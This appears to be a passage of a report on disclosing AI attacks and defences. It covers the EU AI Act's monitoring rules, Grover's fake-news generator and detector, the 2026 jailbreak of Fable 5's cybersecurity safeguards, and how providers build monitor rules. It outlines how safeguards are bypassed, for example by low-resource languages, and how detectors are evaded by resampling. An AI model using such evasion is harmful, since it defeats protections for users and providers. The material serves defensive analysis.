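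These differences could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. It met these requirements, identifying 44.6% and clearing 88.0%. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the manufacturer. The new version learned from the same group of patients as the old one, not from feedback after release. The study is therefore an example of a controlled update, and provides little evidence of how well such a plan would catch a feedback loop.

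Most medical AI doesn't learn continuously. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring it, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices by June 2026 and that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. A locked device can still become less accurate as patients or scanners change. The FDA's adverse-event database is a poor way to detect this, because a gradual decline is not a reportable event.

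### The European rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that occur. For example, a hiring tool could create a feedback loop if it learns only from the careers of people it recommended.

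Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after sale. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The logs that the Act requires can supply some of this data. Neither Article 72 nor the logging requirement prescribes a particular statistic or alarm level, so a provider could use a cumulative sum or a much cruder method.

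These rules are not yet in force for most of the systems they are meant to cover. The amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postpones the duties for systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The date for AI in regulated products is now August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. It is too early to know whether the rules help providers find harmful loops. They would not have covered the GPT-4o update anyway, because a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

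The Act has its own version of a change plan. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change at the initial one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a plan to add a similar option to the EU's separate rules for medical devices. It notes that manufacturers could use the option only for changes they can foresee when they apply, and that foreseeing changes is often impossible for the most innovative systems.

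## Publishing a defence with an attack

Providers often learn how someone could get past their monitors from outside security researchers and academics, many of whom publish what they find. When a new attack might give malicious people too much power, NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* call for defences or other mitigations, "as is standard in computer security". The guidelines go further than the conference's checklist, which lists defences among the mitigations that authors might discuss. Even so, NeurIPS rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

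Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker first, waits for a patch that fixes it, and then publishes. Security researchers call this responsible disclosure. Most users can protect themselves by the time attackers can read about the flaw, and publication lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied impact statements and found that machine-learning authors often leave out mitigations. Their count doesn't measure how many attack papers lack a defence, because it includes other papers, and a paper can contain a defence that its impact statement doesn't mention. A newer count would be more useful if it covered only attack papers and separated defences the authors tested from ones they only recommended.

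### Detectors, repairs, notice and secrecy

Suppose researchers find that a chatbot refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in a language that few people speak. They could publish a detector, such as a program that translates each request into English before a classifier checks it. Providers could add this quickly, but the chatbot would still have the weakness. The researchers could instead publish a repair, such as data for training the chatbot to refuse in that language too. A repair addresses the weakness itself, but it takes longer and may change the chatbot's other answers.

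Advance notice gives the provider time to build a detector or fix the weakness before anyone else hears about the attack. The researchers could also withhold details, such as which language the attack uses. Neither measure stops the attack by itself. If the provider ignores the notice, its users are no safer when the paper appears. If there are only a few dozen likely languages, an attacker could find the right one in an afternoon. Withholding details also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment.

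### Grover, a generator of false news and its detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented both an attack and a defence. Their language model, Grover, writes a news article to fit a headline, a date and the name of a website. It can then invent an author and improve the headline. The researchers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Training the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000. When Grover rewrote propaganda articles, human raters scored the new versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and the originals 2.19.

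The researchers built the detector by adding a layer to a copy of Grover from an earlier point in its training, so that it could classify an article as written by a person or a machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. On a test set with equal numbers of each, where guessing would score 50%, the largest detector was right 91.6% of the time. The paper's summary compares this with 73% for the best existing detectors, but the highest figure for those detectors in the detailed results is 70.1%.

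| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy against the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

Much of Grover's advantage came from its size. The largest Grover detector had more than four times as many parameters as any rival in the test. When the detectors compared each have 355 million parameters, Grover's lead shrinks from about 21 points to 9. A forger with a larger model than the defender's therefore has an advantage too.

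The rest of the gap may come from how Grover chooses words. At each step it ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a set threshold *p*, and picks one of them at random. People sometimes use words from the unlikely remainder. If *p* is 0.96 and a person's writing follows the model's probabilities, the chance that none of 100 tokens comes from the remainder is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. A long text without any such words is therefore suspicious, but a detector has to rank words much as Grover does to know where the remainder begins. A forger can remove the cut-off, but the text then becomes less like human writing as it gets longer.

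The detector also needs examples of the generator's output. When it was trained on few articles from the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing, but adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. This supports the researchers' case for releasing generators, since defenders who have a similar model can make their own training examples. The researchers published their code, gave the largest model only to other researchers at first, and made it public in September 2019.

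If one article in 100 on a news site were machine-written, a detector that was 92% accurate on both human-written and machine-written articles would be right about only one in ten of the articles it flagged. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan articles with models like Grover but keep people involved, partly because of the risk of flagging real news.

### Detecting machine-written text since Grover

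False accusations have since become a central concern, because teachers and publishers use detectors to judge individual people. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a recent detector, describes false positives as unacceptable in academic settings and reports how much machine-written text the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human writing. Even at that rate, a university that checked 1,000 honest essays would falsely accuse about ten students.

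Some commercial detectors now do very well in simple tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on texts generated by three recent models. With only 200 human texts, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts also came from a public benchmark, which a developer could have used to train a detector.

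*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) deals with this second problem by ignoring benchmark results that overlap with a detector's training data. The study uses two detectors to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, based on pages collected from 2019 to 2026. Pages from before 2022 serve as a check on false positives, because machine-written text was much rarer then. If *a* is the share of pages that a detector flags, *r* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the simplest correction for its errors is:

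machine-written share = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 3% of pages. The estimated true share is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%, just over a third of the share flagged. The study's method is more complex and also estimates the uncertainty.

A detector of machine-written text is now less useful for finding false news. Zellers and colleagues noted that some websites were already publishing accurate articles that software had written from templates. Many honest people now write with a chatbot's help, so even a perfect detector would flag their work along with the propaganda.

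### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Grover appeared during an argument about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and described its staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

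Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether this comparison with computer security works. They ask which attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and which could use it. Publication helps moderately skilled attackers most, because experts can discover the method themselves and beginners can't apply it. The Brown students showed that capable people could copy GPT-2, but this is weaker evidence that an ordinary spammer could.

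The main questions for defenders are whether they already knew about the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually have a fix that is easy to distribute, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and many programs install patches automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

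Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a few criminals already use a flaw to make a total of two attacks a day. Publication would raise this to 50 a day, and the developer needs 14 days to write a repair after learning of the flaw. The table gives the number of attacks over 300 days.

| | Tell nobody | Publish at once | Tell the developer, publish after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | 600 | 700 | 28 |
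| A model people have downloaded | 600 | 15,000 | 14,328 |

Telling the developer first is by far the best choice for software that updates itself. This hardly helps with an open-weight model, because existing copies keep working. Publication could still help if it led others to protect themselves, for example by fixing the software that criminals were using the model to attack.

The case for secrecy depends on how soon attackers would find the method themselves. If the method became common knowledge after 30 days, keeping it secret until then would lead to 13,560 attacks with the downloaded model, only about 10% fewer than publishing at once. Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, because every group could use the same excuse. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want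 the whole field to follow.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. This seems right for false news, because a convincing article exploits its readers' credulity, which a software patch can't fix. It is less convincing for jailbreaks of a model that runs only on its provider's servers, because the provider can add a new monitor for all users at once. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

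### The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5

Advance notice can have consequences researchers don't intend. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

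On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Jimmy Goodrich, who called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from research on the models.

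The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

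The bypass probably gave attackers little. With it, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including two from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but outsiders had little to compare with its account. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter had not given specific details of its concern.

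There was also no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it is rated level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious then, but would be rated level 0 today because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic is right about what other models could do, the Amazon finding would probably rank near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic published the draft after the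 dispute. A government might reasonably give more weight to what a bypass suggests about the safeguards in general.

### How a reported attack becomes a monitor rule

A provider first repeats the attack to confirm that it works. It then has to find out why it works, because a rule that blocks only the exact words in a report will miss variations. Staff can write many versions of the attack, perhaps with a language model's help, along with harmless requests that look similar. For the Fable 5 bypass, the harmless requests would include ordinary ones to find and fix mistakes in code.

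The type of rule depends on the attack. If attackers keep reusing a passage of text, a search for near-copies may be enough. If they vary the wording, the provider may have to retrain a classifier or probe. If no single exchange reveals the attack, the monitor has to compare each query with earlier ones.

Before the rule blocks anything, the provider can run it in the background on live traffic to see how many harmless requests it would flag, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. The provider can also search its stored exchanges for people who used the attack before anyone reported it.

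For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, but gives no figure.

The 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported, and attackers can try others. Anthropic has therefore opened a programme for submitting new jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

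### How to judge a published defence

Many published defences have failed adaptive tests, and Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. A defence published with an attack may therefore offer readers little protection. The table uses five questions to judge two defences, Grover's detector and the new Fable 5 classifier.

| Question | Grover's detector | New Fable 5 classifier |
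|---|---|---|
| What threat should it stop? | A forger who generates a whole news article | The technique in Amazon's report |
| Did people who knew the defence try to defeat it? | Partly; the researchers used the generator settings that were hardest to detect | US government researchers tested it, but Anthropic gives few details |
| What does it cost ordinary users? | The main results combine both kinds of error in one accuracy figure | More false flags on programming, with no figure |
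| Can others run it? | Yes, the code is public | Not independently; Anthropic runs it on its own service |
| Has anyone tested it again? | The researchers also tried it on GPT-2's text, with 96% accuracy | Researchers can submit new jailbreaks |

A good result shows only that a defence works against the stated threat. Grover was not tested against a forger who changes a few sentences in a real article, so its 92% accuracy does not show how well it would detect one. The adaptive test should also give attackers enough time and a reason to try hard. Using the generator setting that is hardest to detect is a start, but a determined forger might also edit the text or train a model to get past the detector.

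Releasing the code lets others check a defence, but it also helps attackers. If Grover's detector catches 91.6% of machine-written articles, a forger who has a copy can keep generating articles until one gets through, which takes about 12 attempts on average if the results are independent. A detector that caught 99% would raise the average to only 100 attempts, which is still little work for a computer. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing its method and test results while giving the working version only to independent testers.

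A defence can also stop working after it has passed a test. A new model may respond differently to an old attack, or the provider may loosen a classifier to reduce false positives. The provider can keep every confirmed attack in a test set and rerun them all before each update, adding new variations to check that the defence doesn't block only the old ones.
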